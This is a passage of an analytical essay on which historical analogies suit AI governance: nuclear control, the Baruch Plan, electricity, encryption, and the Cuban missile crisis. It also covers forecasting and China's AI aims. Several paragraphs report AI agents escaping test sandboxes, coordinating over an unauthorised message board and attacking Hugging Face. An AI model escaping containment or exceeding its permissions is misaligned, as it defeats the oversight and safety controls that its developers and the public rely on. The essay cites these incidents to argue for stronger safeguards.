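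Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, one of the teams that Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no counterpart to the release of trained weights. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying a model leaves nothing missing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that anyone who has an openly released model can cheaply remove its safeguards by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little further on new data. Controlling chips therefore has a causal likeness to controlling uranium while a company is training a model, but that likeness largely disappears once the weights are outside the company's control.

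Ownership is another difference. Participants at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies drive AI research for commercial reasons. This is a serious objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one to comparing it with nuclear power, because private companies run most American nuclear power stations under licences that a regulator can withdraw.

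Civilian use makes AI harder to restrict than nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, so an inspector can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. AI has no comparable measure, and a model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for an attacker. Restrictions on AI would also affect far more industries. Even nuclear technology's civilian and military uses were not fully separate. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share nuclear technology for civilian use. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the programme probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of today's system for preventing that spread.

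Verification was a problem for nuclear diplomats too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet governments were divided over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept three. Inspections mattered because instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That summer the two governments agreed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect cheating from outside. An AI treaty might similarly cover large data centres, which are hard to hide, but not the software inside them. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was in successful nuclear agreements if negotiators concentrate on chips and develop the technical methods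 early.

Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about that of the bomb, and AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that AI incidents so far are too remote from most people's lives to produce lasting pressure for oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that models escaped from test environments and reached the internet without permission, but no large-scale harm followed.

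The essay is probably right about public pressure, but Hiroshima is weaker evidence for the political effect of a disaster than it seems. The first plan for international control had failed by the end of 1946, and governments did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

AI may also never produce a single decisive event. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow climate damage that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that treating AI like a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

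### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. It came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because most of the steps in peaceful and military work are the same. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, since any country that had its own dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for.

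President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto, and in June 1946 he offered to give up American bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed first. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

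Researchers have drawn different lessons for AI from this failure. By Hatz's account, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) emphasise that the plan got as far as it did. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb and a sense of crisis made people take seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to causes including the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, American domestic politics and excessive secrecy, which they think can damage deliberation and trust. Someone persuaded by this would draft ambitious plans for AI now, so that the plans are ready if a similar opportunity arises.

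Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because its terms looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

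These lessons conflict over timing. Zaidi and Dafoe's account makes the early, unsettled years look like the best opportunity for agreement, whereas Boudreaux and colleagues' account suggests that agreement has to wait until rivals are closer to parity. The 1946 negotiations don't show which is right. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and if he would have refused any plan that stopped it, neither fairer terms nor less secrecy would have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case. The argument about fairness does have other support, since governments rarely sign away a capability that a rival keeps.

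### The criticisms of autumn 2026

In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Gibbons compares who controls nuclear weapons and frontier AI, and how well those people guard them. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide nearly alone to release a model. But Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Gibbons finds few comparable checks on AI executives, who answer mainly to investors.

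She also contrasts AI companies' practices with what the US military calls *surety*, the effort to ensure that nobody steals a nuclear weapon or launches one without authority. AI companies distribute most of their models widely because their business depends on it. Even models they intend to keep internal may escape. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment, on a task that its designers believed impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then used a security flaw to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the information they needed.

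Gibbons therefore argues for stricter sandboxes, binding rules for every company, and possibly delays in releasing more capable models. She uses nuclear weapons as a standard of care rather than as a prediction. She argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts say, people should guard them as carefully as nuclear weapons. Most of the differences listed above don't undermine this argument, but it depends on how dangerous the models are, which the comparison can't establish.

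Her article also questions the Manhattan Project as a model. The project grew out of a 1939 letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason to race China should therefore say how they know what China is doing, and at what point they would stop. AI Frontiers adds that a country either had the bomb or didn't, while an advantage in AI is a matter of degree, so an AI race may have no finish line.

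The *Foreign Affairs* essay questions how much treaties and inspectors contributed to the nuclear record. The bomb has spread to far fewer countries than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, but the essay attributes much of this to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Israel bombed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and built it. Like Gavin, the essay allows for luck in explaining the absence of nuclear war, and cites a Soviet submarine that nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. Digi24, a Romanian news outlet, stresses the essay's warning that a regime modelled on the nuclear record would ignore the features that make AI difficult to control.

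In an October podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

Of the nuclear-style proposals, a full copy of the IAEA is the most vulnerable to these criticisms, because much of what its inspectors would have to find is software. A narrower agency that counted chips and inspected large data centres could still work, at least until developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

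The essay also discusses a proposal by Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would allow only countries with adequate domestic regulation to own powerful chips. The history of South Korea and Taiwan suggests that such a scheme could work if great powers enforced it but would achieve little otherwise. Its supporters should therefore expect it to rely more on coercion than the word "treaty" implies.

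Proposals that borrow from nuclear power regulation hold up almost entirely. They need no agreement with China, and they already assume private owners and civilian use. Their technical weakness is that engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how a frontier model fails.

### Electricity and "AI as Normal Technology"

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, to enter international politics the way other non-kinetic technologies (those that do not work by physical force) have, rather than the way nuclear weapons did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for comparing AI to ordinary technologies in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, at a pace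 that people and institutions largely set, and will remain a tool under human control. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

Their argument depends on separating four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people try the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast while the last barely moves. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not see the main gain in productivity until the 1920s. At first owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The gain came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work.

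Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also describe a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but when independent researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give people in medicine and other safety-critical fields good reason to adopt AI slowly.

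The distinction between capability and use also explains their doubts about tests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed the American bar exam with a high score, but practicing law involves more than answering exam questions. A system can do well on a test and still be too unreliable to do the job, or lack the necessary knowledge of a firm's clients and habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend nearly the opposite of non-proliferation. They doubt that governments can keep capable models from spreading and worry that trying would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer *resilience*, which means strengthening whatever an attacker might target. For example, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, whereas a request to a model for a persuasive email often contains no sign of what the user wants it for.

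The usual reply is that AI differs from electricity most importantly in that it can do cognitive work, including the work of improving AI. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes this case. It comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI being used to improve AI. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors, but an AI agent that can read a company's files and use its software could join an office much as a new employee does. AI companies could also use their own models to develop better ones without waiting for anyone else to adopt the technology.

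### Evidence from 2026

The figures on adoption mostly favour Narayanan and Kapoor so far. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that American output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the previous two years. If AI were already doing a large share of the country's work, growth should probably be higher. Spending is growing much faster. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. One would expect rapid buying with little gain in output if companies were still at the stage of swapping the steam engine for a motor, but one would also expect it shortly before a sharp rise, so the productivity figures of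 the next two or three years will be more informative.

Their point about tests is now somewhat weaker. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects rather than exam questions, has risen steeply since late 2025. The index still measures capability rather than use, but its tasks are much closer to actual work than the bar exam was.

The comparison with electricity looks weakest on AI research. AI models can help with the research that produces better models, while better motors never gave factory owners a comparable way to speed up the invention of still better motors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 recruited experts and to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Measured against the best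 human attempt on each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, choosing experiments is only one part of research, and a company still needs chips and time to train a new model.

The evidence on adoption and the evidence on research bear on different questions. Slow adoption is good evidence of how quickly AI will change offices and hospitals, but it provides little evidence of how capable AI will become, because the companies that build AI are also the first to use it. Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse or accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not depend on prior adoption by hospitals or law firms. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, just as software companies have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers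 do. This answer is convincing where defenders can act quickly, but less so for biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to distribute than software patches.

### How the comparison changes the policy

Vermeer, writing for RAND, compared AI with four technologies and asked under what conditions each one's history would be a useful guide.

| Comparison | When it suits AI, by Vermeer's account | Policy in the original case |
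| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology | Serious and broad risks, costly to acquire, physical parts that inspectors can monitor | International agency, treaties and inspections |
| The internet | Minimal risks | Public funding, private development and standards |
| Genetic engineering | Easy to obtain but possibly very dangerous | Voluntary pause, then rules that scientists helped to write |
| Encryption | He advises caution about following it | Export controls and security review |

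He uses encryption as a cautionary example. In the 1970s academics invented a strong form of it that anyone could use, and the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to limit its spread. For about two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted exports. The controls probably slowed its spread around the world, but the people who most worried the agency could still get it. American companies appear to have lost sales to foreign competitors, and the weakened versions they made for export left security holes that still caused problems many years later.

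Genetic engineering had a more encouraging start. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared this might create microbes that cause cancer. They voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The restraint did not last forever. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of China's rules, and other researchers who knew about his work had not stopped him. Frontier AI companies have investors and competitors, so their situation is less similar to that of the small group of scientists whose shared concern about safety had made the voluntary pause work.

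The row of the table that best fits frontier AI can change over a model's life. Training is expensive and depends on large buildings full of chips, which roughly meets Vermeer's conditions for the nuclear comparison. If the company then publishes the weights, the model becomes cheap to copy and hard to recall, so encryption or genetic engineering is a better comparison. A government that relied only on the nuclear comparison would have no plan for what happens after a release, while one that relied only on encryption might give up on control during training, when control is still feasible.

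The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, drew on a different set of cases: the early internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and the energy industry. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the harms of smoking despite evidence from their own research, and oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately long before the companies acknowledged it. The report used these cases to argue for making AI companies publish more about their models, protecting employees who report dangers, and letting outsiders check the companies' safety claims.

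Both studies discuss the internet but emphasize different parts of its history. Vermeer treats it as close to a best case for letting private developers lead with public money, though he adds that early design decisions became hard to change later. The California report focuses on that problem and treats the internet as evidence that governments should act while the technology is still taking shape. The same history can therefore support restraint or early regulation, depending on which part an adviser chooses.

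The lesson from tobacco depends on a much narrower similarity than the nuclear or electrical comparisons do. Companies need only know things about their products that outsiders can't easily check, and that they could lose money by revealing. Both are true of frontier AI, whether or not it ever becomes as dangerous as a nuclear bomb. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits, although the tobacco case is a particularly strong argument for them.

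## How to use historical contingency and knowledge of the actors

Besides drawing analogies with other cases, an analyst can study the present one by asking how the people and institutions involved came to their position, what they want, and what they might still do differently. To judge the case for an AI race, for example, an analyst could ask who in Beijing decides how much computing power goes into training large models, and what advisers have told them, instead of drawing a lesson from the Manhattan Project.

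This method suits unprecedented technologies because the people who control a new device usually have a long record of past behavior. Its weakness is that analysts can mistake a detailed, convincing story about a leader for knowledge of what the leader will do next.

### Gavin's questions

In *Thinking Historically* (2025), Gavin calls the habit of mind behind this method *historical sensibility*. He means a temperament that is comfortable with uncertainty, pays attention to context, and expects accidents and unintended consequences. Shaw (2025), in *Johns Hopkins Scholar Shows that Knowing History is Invaluable to Statesmanship*, lists the questions that Gavin wants leaders to ask:

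- What chain of events led to the present situation?
- What is happening elsewhere at the same time?
- Which assumptions has nobody stated?
- What matters most?
- Which outcomes are likely, and which others are possible?
- How fast are events moving?
- Is any outcome bound to happen?

The first question calls for a chronology, as Neustadt and May's procedure does, but Gavin adds that the starting date changes the story. An account of American relations with China that begins in 1945 will suggest different causes from one that begins with China's economic rise, so it is worth trying both. The second question is easier to forget. While the American government was escalating the war in Vietnam, it was also working with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who studied only the war would have misjudged how hostile the two governments were to each other.

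The last question guards against *outcome bias*, the tendency to see what happened as inevitable. Gavin's remedy is to reconstruct what people knew at the time. He supports his approach with examples, such as Bernanke in 2008, rather than tests, so these questions are about as well supported as Neustadt and May's checklist.

### Changing one thing at a time

To judge whether a choice mattered, one has to imagine it going differently. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin recommend changing as little of the historical record as possible. "If Kennedy and Khrushchev had trusted each other, there would have been no missile crisis" fails this standard, because trust between them would have required a different Cold War. "If clouds had covered Cuba on 14 October 1962" meets it, because it changes only one day's weather.

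The analyst then traces the consequences step by step, giving a reason for each, and stops when they have no reason for the next. A long chain can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, chance of happening.

### The estimate of September 1962

In 1961 American-backed Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro and failed at the Bay of Pigs. The following summer Soviet ships began carrying large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which concluded that the arms were mainly meant to protect Castro from another American attempt. The agencies considered the possibility that the Soviets would put medium- and intermediate-range missiles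 on the island, and conceded that this would bring a considerable military advantage. But they judged such a deployment "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His unusually frank account of how his colleagues reasoned lets readers distinguish their use of precedent, assumed rationality and personal knowledge.

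The board had no direct evidence of missiles, so it relied heavily on precedent. It reviewed how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and found them cautious. This was a reasonable start, but none of those crises had involved a new communist ally 90 miles from Florida that Moscow expected the United States to invade, so the record was a poor guide to what Soviet leaders would risk in Cuba.

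The board then assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro and would see that missiles might provoke an invasion. Kent wrote that they missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought foreign leaders are usually predictable because they are sane, have to consult advisers, know their country's traditional interests and are well informed. In this case he doubted that they were well informed. He wondered whether the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the American mood accurately but Moscow had preferred the information its spies had stolen.

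Personal knowledge of the actors helped less than one might expect. The board consulted its usual Soviet experts, who tried to reason as the leadership did, but they did not foresee the decision. Kent also scorned artificial ways of simulating an enemy's thinking. He recalled an intelligence service that recruited former Communists to play the Kremlin staff. The recruits produced faultless Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

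*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), a later CIA review, finds that the board had in effect imagined a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian. Nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Moscow understood American feelings about Cuba. According to Smith, Khrushchev feared an American invasion and calculated that once the missiles were operational, the United States would not dare to act.

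If this is right, the board was correct that the main Soviet aim was to deter an attack on Castro. It was wrong about the means, and Kent admits that it never considered that Soviet leaders might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent. Khrushchev could therefore have been rational in the ordinary sense of choosing what seemed to serve his goals given his beliefs, and the board's mistake was to assume that he shared American beliefs.

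Kent instead suspected that the Soviets acted because they had seen the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and American setbacks in Laos as signs of weakness. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, replies that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. The two explanations call for opposite policies, because a leader who thinks his opponent weak needs a firmer warning, while one who fears an invasion may need reassurance.

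Kent argued that no method could have predicted the decision reliably, and that events partly vindicated the board because Khrushchev had misjudged the American reaction. This is a good defence of the board against blame but a weaker defence of the document, whose readers needed to know how much depended on one unchecked assumption. Kent disliked estimates that list every possible disaster, because readers stop listening or panic. But the board could have said that missiles were unlikely, explained that this judgment depended on Moscow understanding American opinion, and given a rough probability.

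### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, was an industrialist rather than a Soviet specialist, and he disagreed with his own analysts. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* dates his first warning about medium-range missiles to 10 August, but he wrote it after the photographs had proved him right. The cables he sent in September from his honeymoon in France are better evidence. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on them quotes his argument that the new air defences in Cuba were too costly to make sense unless they were there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles, from American aircraft. On 20 September he added that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to get a base in Cuba, because the base would give it something valuable to trade in its other disputes with Washington.

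The analysts considered this and thought the air defences had more ordinary explanations. McCone was right, but this was one judgement, and his hunch on 7 September had been about portable short-range missiles. Smith mentions a scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's dissent. It does at least contain a useful question, because McCone asked what would make something expensive that Soviet leaders were doing now worth the money, while the board asked what they usually did.

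McCone's absence also makes a good exercise in contingency. On 10 September officials restricted flights over Cuba, largely because the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was worried about losing a plane. One U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and Taiwan had lost another over China. For more than a month no flight covered western Cuba. McCone objected strongly when he returned, on 4 October, and the decisive flight took place ten days later. If he had married a month later and spent September in Washington, he could have objected on 10 September. If the government had then moved at the same speed, a plane would have photographed the area about three weeks sooner.

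Earlier reconnaissance might not have found anything. Kent points out that the photographs taken in September showed no missile sites, and less had been built then. So this small change in the record supports only the modest conclusion that the date of the discovery depended partly on who was present. It gives no reason to think the crisis would have been avoided.

### Thompson and the reply to Khrushchev

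Llewellyn Thompson, who had spent five years as ambassador in Moscow and knew Khrushchev well, joined the ExComm, the group of advisers Kennedy assembled during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately, suggesting he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

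Kennedy thought that Khrushchev could not retreat from a demand he had made in public. In the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Thompson disagrees. He said Khrushchev cared about being able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion", and that the first offer, made in a private letter, already gave him that. Kennedy agreed to try. Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, welcomed the private letter and asked first for a halt to work on the bases. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles.

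Thompson's daughters credit him in their biography with anticipating Khrushchev's reactions correctly, and they record that Rusk called him "our Russian in the Room" (Thompson and Thompson, 2018). But Khrushchev's acceptance does not by itself show that Thompson's advice was right, because Kennedy had also given Khrushchev what he wanted in Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. The historian Sheldon Stern uses the tapes to argue in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* (History News Network) that Thompson never convinced Kennedy. The president kept predicting that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again, and he and Rusk prepared a further plan in which the United Nations would propose the trade.

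A little evidence supports Thompson. In the Soviet leadership's minutes for 28 October, the Wilson Center's *Protocol No. 63* (1962), the agreement to dismantle the missiles comes before the item about Dobrynin's conversation with Robert Kennedy. Khrushchev may therefore have decided to withdraw them before he knew about the offer on Turkey, but the minutes are too brief to prove it.

Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev had limits. At Thompson's farewell meeting in Moscow, when the operation was already under way, Khrushchev talked about Soviet ships going to Cuba and complained about American bases around the Soviet Union, but Thompson did not guess what was coming. In October he believed the main reason for the missiles was West Berlin, whereas Smith's account emphasises the fear of an invasion. Thompson seems to have been better at judging what Khrushchev could accept than at working out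 why he had acted.

It also helps to imagine the meeting on 27 October without Thompson. President Kennedy would probably have sent a similar reply, because McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter since that morning, and Robert Kennedy and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen argued for the same course. Thompson, the only person present who had spent years talking to Khrushchev, supplied a reason to think the reply might work.

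### Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the thought of how many might soon have them. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes his figure of ten by 1970, and Real Time 1960s, a digest of that period's news, also gives his figure of 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries.

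By 1970 five countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel, which has never confirmed having one, had probably built one too. India tested a device in 1974. That makes seven countries by 1975, less than half of Kennedy's lower figure. There are nine today.

Some of the explanations involve decisions that governments could have made differently. One was to pressure allies who wanted the bomb, and Gavin finds that the United States was willing to work with the Soviet Union to do so. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, many countries wanted nuclear power, which could have given them a route to weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to block. Supplier countries responded by agreeing on tighter controls over nuclear exports. Other decisions made the bomb's spread more likely. President Nixon's administration did little to persuade countries to join the treaty, and Australia,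 Italy and Japan seem to have used the period between signing and ratifying it to reconsider whether to build a bomb.

One plausible change in American policy would have closed only part of the gap between Kennedy's figures and the outcome. If American presidents had tolerated the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, and both had succeeded, nine countries would have had the bomb around 1980. If Japan had felt obliged to follow, there would have been ten. So either several governments' decisions mattered, or fewer countries wanted the bomb than Kennedy supposed.

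Kennedy's forecast was conditional. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said that nuclear weapons would spread unless the negotiations succeeded. They partly succeeded that summer, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether he was wrong about a world without any agreement. A warning may also help to prevent what it predicts. But anyone whose alarming forecast fails can defend it in these ways. The defence is more credible if the forecaster said in advance which countries would build the bomb if the policy failed, and by when, because others can then check whether those countries were trying and what stopped them.

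### How well experts predict

A few famous cases cannot show whether expert knowledge generally improves predictions. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides much better evidence. From the 1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock scored the probabilities against what happened.

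On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers an equal chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings. But they did worse than simple rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent trend, and worse still than formal statistical models. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. Overconfidence was part of the problem. About 15 per cent of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not.

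Tetlock also found that how experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from *hedgehogs*, who explain most things by one big idea, to *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. He borrowed the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes made more accurate forecasts, though even they did not clearly beat the better statistical rules. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own speciality, probably because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for what their theory implied.

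These results suggest that Kent's board deserves a better reputation. Expecting Soviet leaders to behave as before was close to one of the simple rules that beat Tetlock's experts, and Kent says that hundreds of his office's other estimates were correct. But such a rule will always miss a break with the past. If a rule is right 95 times in 100 and the other five cases include a nuclear crisis, a president needs warning of that crisis more than a high average accuracy.

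Defenders of area knowledge usually answer that Tetlock measured only how well experts assign probabilities, and that explaining motives and finding options are different tasks. Thompson, for example, saw that Khrushchev needed something he could present as a success, which suggested a reply the Americans could write. McCone's suspicion was useful because it gave a reason to photograph western Cuba, and would have been useful even if the photographs had shown nothing.

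This reply is limited because choosing between options usually requires some view of how likely each is to work. Kennedy used Thompson's idea without relying on Thompson's confidence. He sent the letter, offered the secret concession on Turkey and prepared another plan in case both failed. This suggests that specialists can explain what an actor might want and propose what to try, while the probabilities should come from base rates, statistical rules or people with a good forecasting record (recent tournaments have identified some). Specialists should also say which fact would show that their explanation is wrong.

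### Whose knowledge counts for frontier AI

No single group of experts covers frontier AI. Engineers know what models can do and where they fail, but this is little help in predicting how a cabinet will respond. People who know the laboratories can say who decides to release a model, what the company has promised investors, and which staff could stop a launch. But many of them work for those companies or own shares in them, and others left after a quarrel. China specialists can read official documents in Chinese and know which institutions matter, though few could judge a technical claim about training.

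An engineer's opinion of Beijing's intentions therefore deserves no special weight, and neither does a China specialist's opinion of when AI will surpass people. Public debate often ignores this. American executives and officials have repeatedly said that China's leadership is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superhuman AI, and some use the claim to argue against slowing down.

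The claim is easier to assess in three parts. The first is that China's leadership wants to lead the world in AI, which is official policy. A 2017 government plan set 2030 as the target date, and *Full Stack* (Chan and colleagues, RAND, June 2025) describes state support at every level from chips to applications. The second is that some Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superhuman AI as the ultimate aim.

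The third part is that the leadership is directing the country's resources towards reaching superhuman AI first. The argument for racing depends on this part, and the evidence for it is much weaker. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI development should be oriented towards applications, and he stressed self-reliance in chips and software. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government preparing for a single decisive breakthrough would not need such targets, although it might set them anyway.

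Translation causes some of the confusion. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English-language reports can translate this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. A reader who knows only the first translation will think the Politburo was setting policy on AGI, when it may have meant general-purpose AI.

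Some specialists do see a state effort to reach AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (May 2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe a government-backed programme in Wuhan to put AI into factories, commerce and public administration so that it learns from the real world. They regard this as an alternative path to general intelligence. If they are right, the contrast between applications and AGI is partly false, because Chinese planners may hope to reach AGI through applications. But a slow, city-wide experiment still differs from a crash programme to train the largest possible model before the Americans do.

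On the evidence from 2025, an analyst should accept the first two parts of the claim and treat the third as unproven. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those the documents discuss. Like the estimate of September 1962, this conclusion also relies on a government's stated policy and past practice, and the published documents would look much the same if there were a secret programme.

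McCone's question offers a partial check on the claim of a race. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so the state has to give up some uses of them to pursue others, and its choices are hard to explain away. The claim would become much more credible if officials started taking chips from profitable companies and concentrating them in one or two closely guarded training projects, and less credible if they kept spreading them among hospitals, factories and competing firms.

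## How to build a rational-actor model and read its results

When McCone asked what would make the air defences in Cuba worth their cost, he was working out an opponent's incentives in his head. Someone who builds a rational-actor model does this on paper, where other people can see which assumptions lead to the conclusion. The steps are:

1. Name the players. These are the people, firms or governments whose choices could change the outcome.
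2. List the options open to each.
3. State what each player knows when choosing, including what it knows about the others.
4. Give each player a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoffs have to reflect what that player wants and believes, which is where the American estimate of September 1962 went wrong about Khrushchev.
5. Find the equilibrium by checking each combination for a player who would gain by switching.
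6. Change the assumptions one at a time and note where the answer changes.

For an unprecedented technology, the sixth step is often the most informative, because the payoffs are guesses.

### One race, three games

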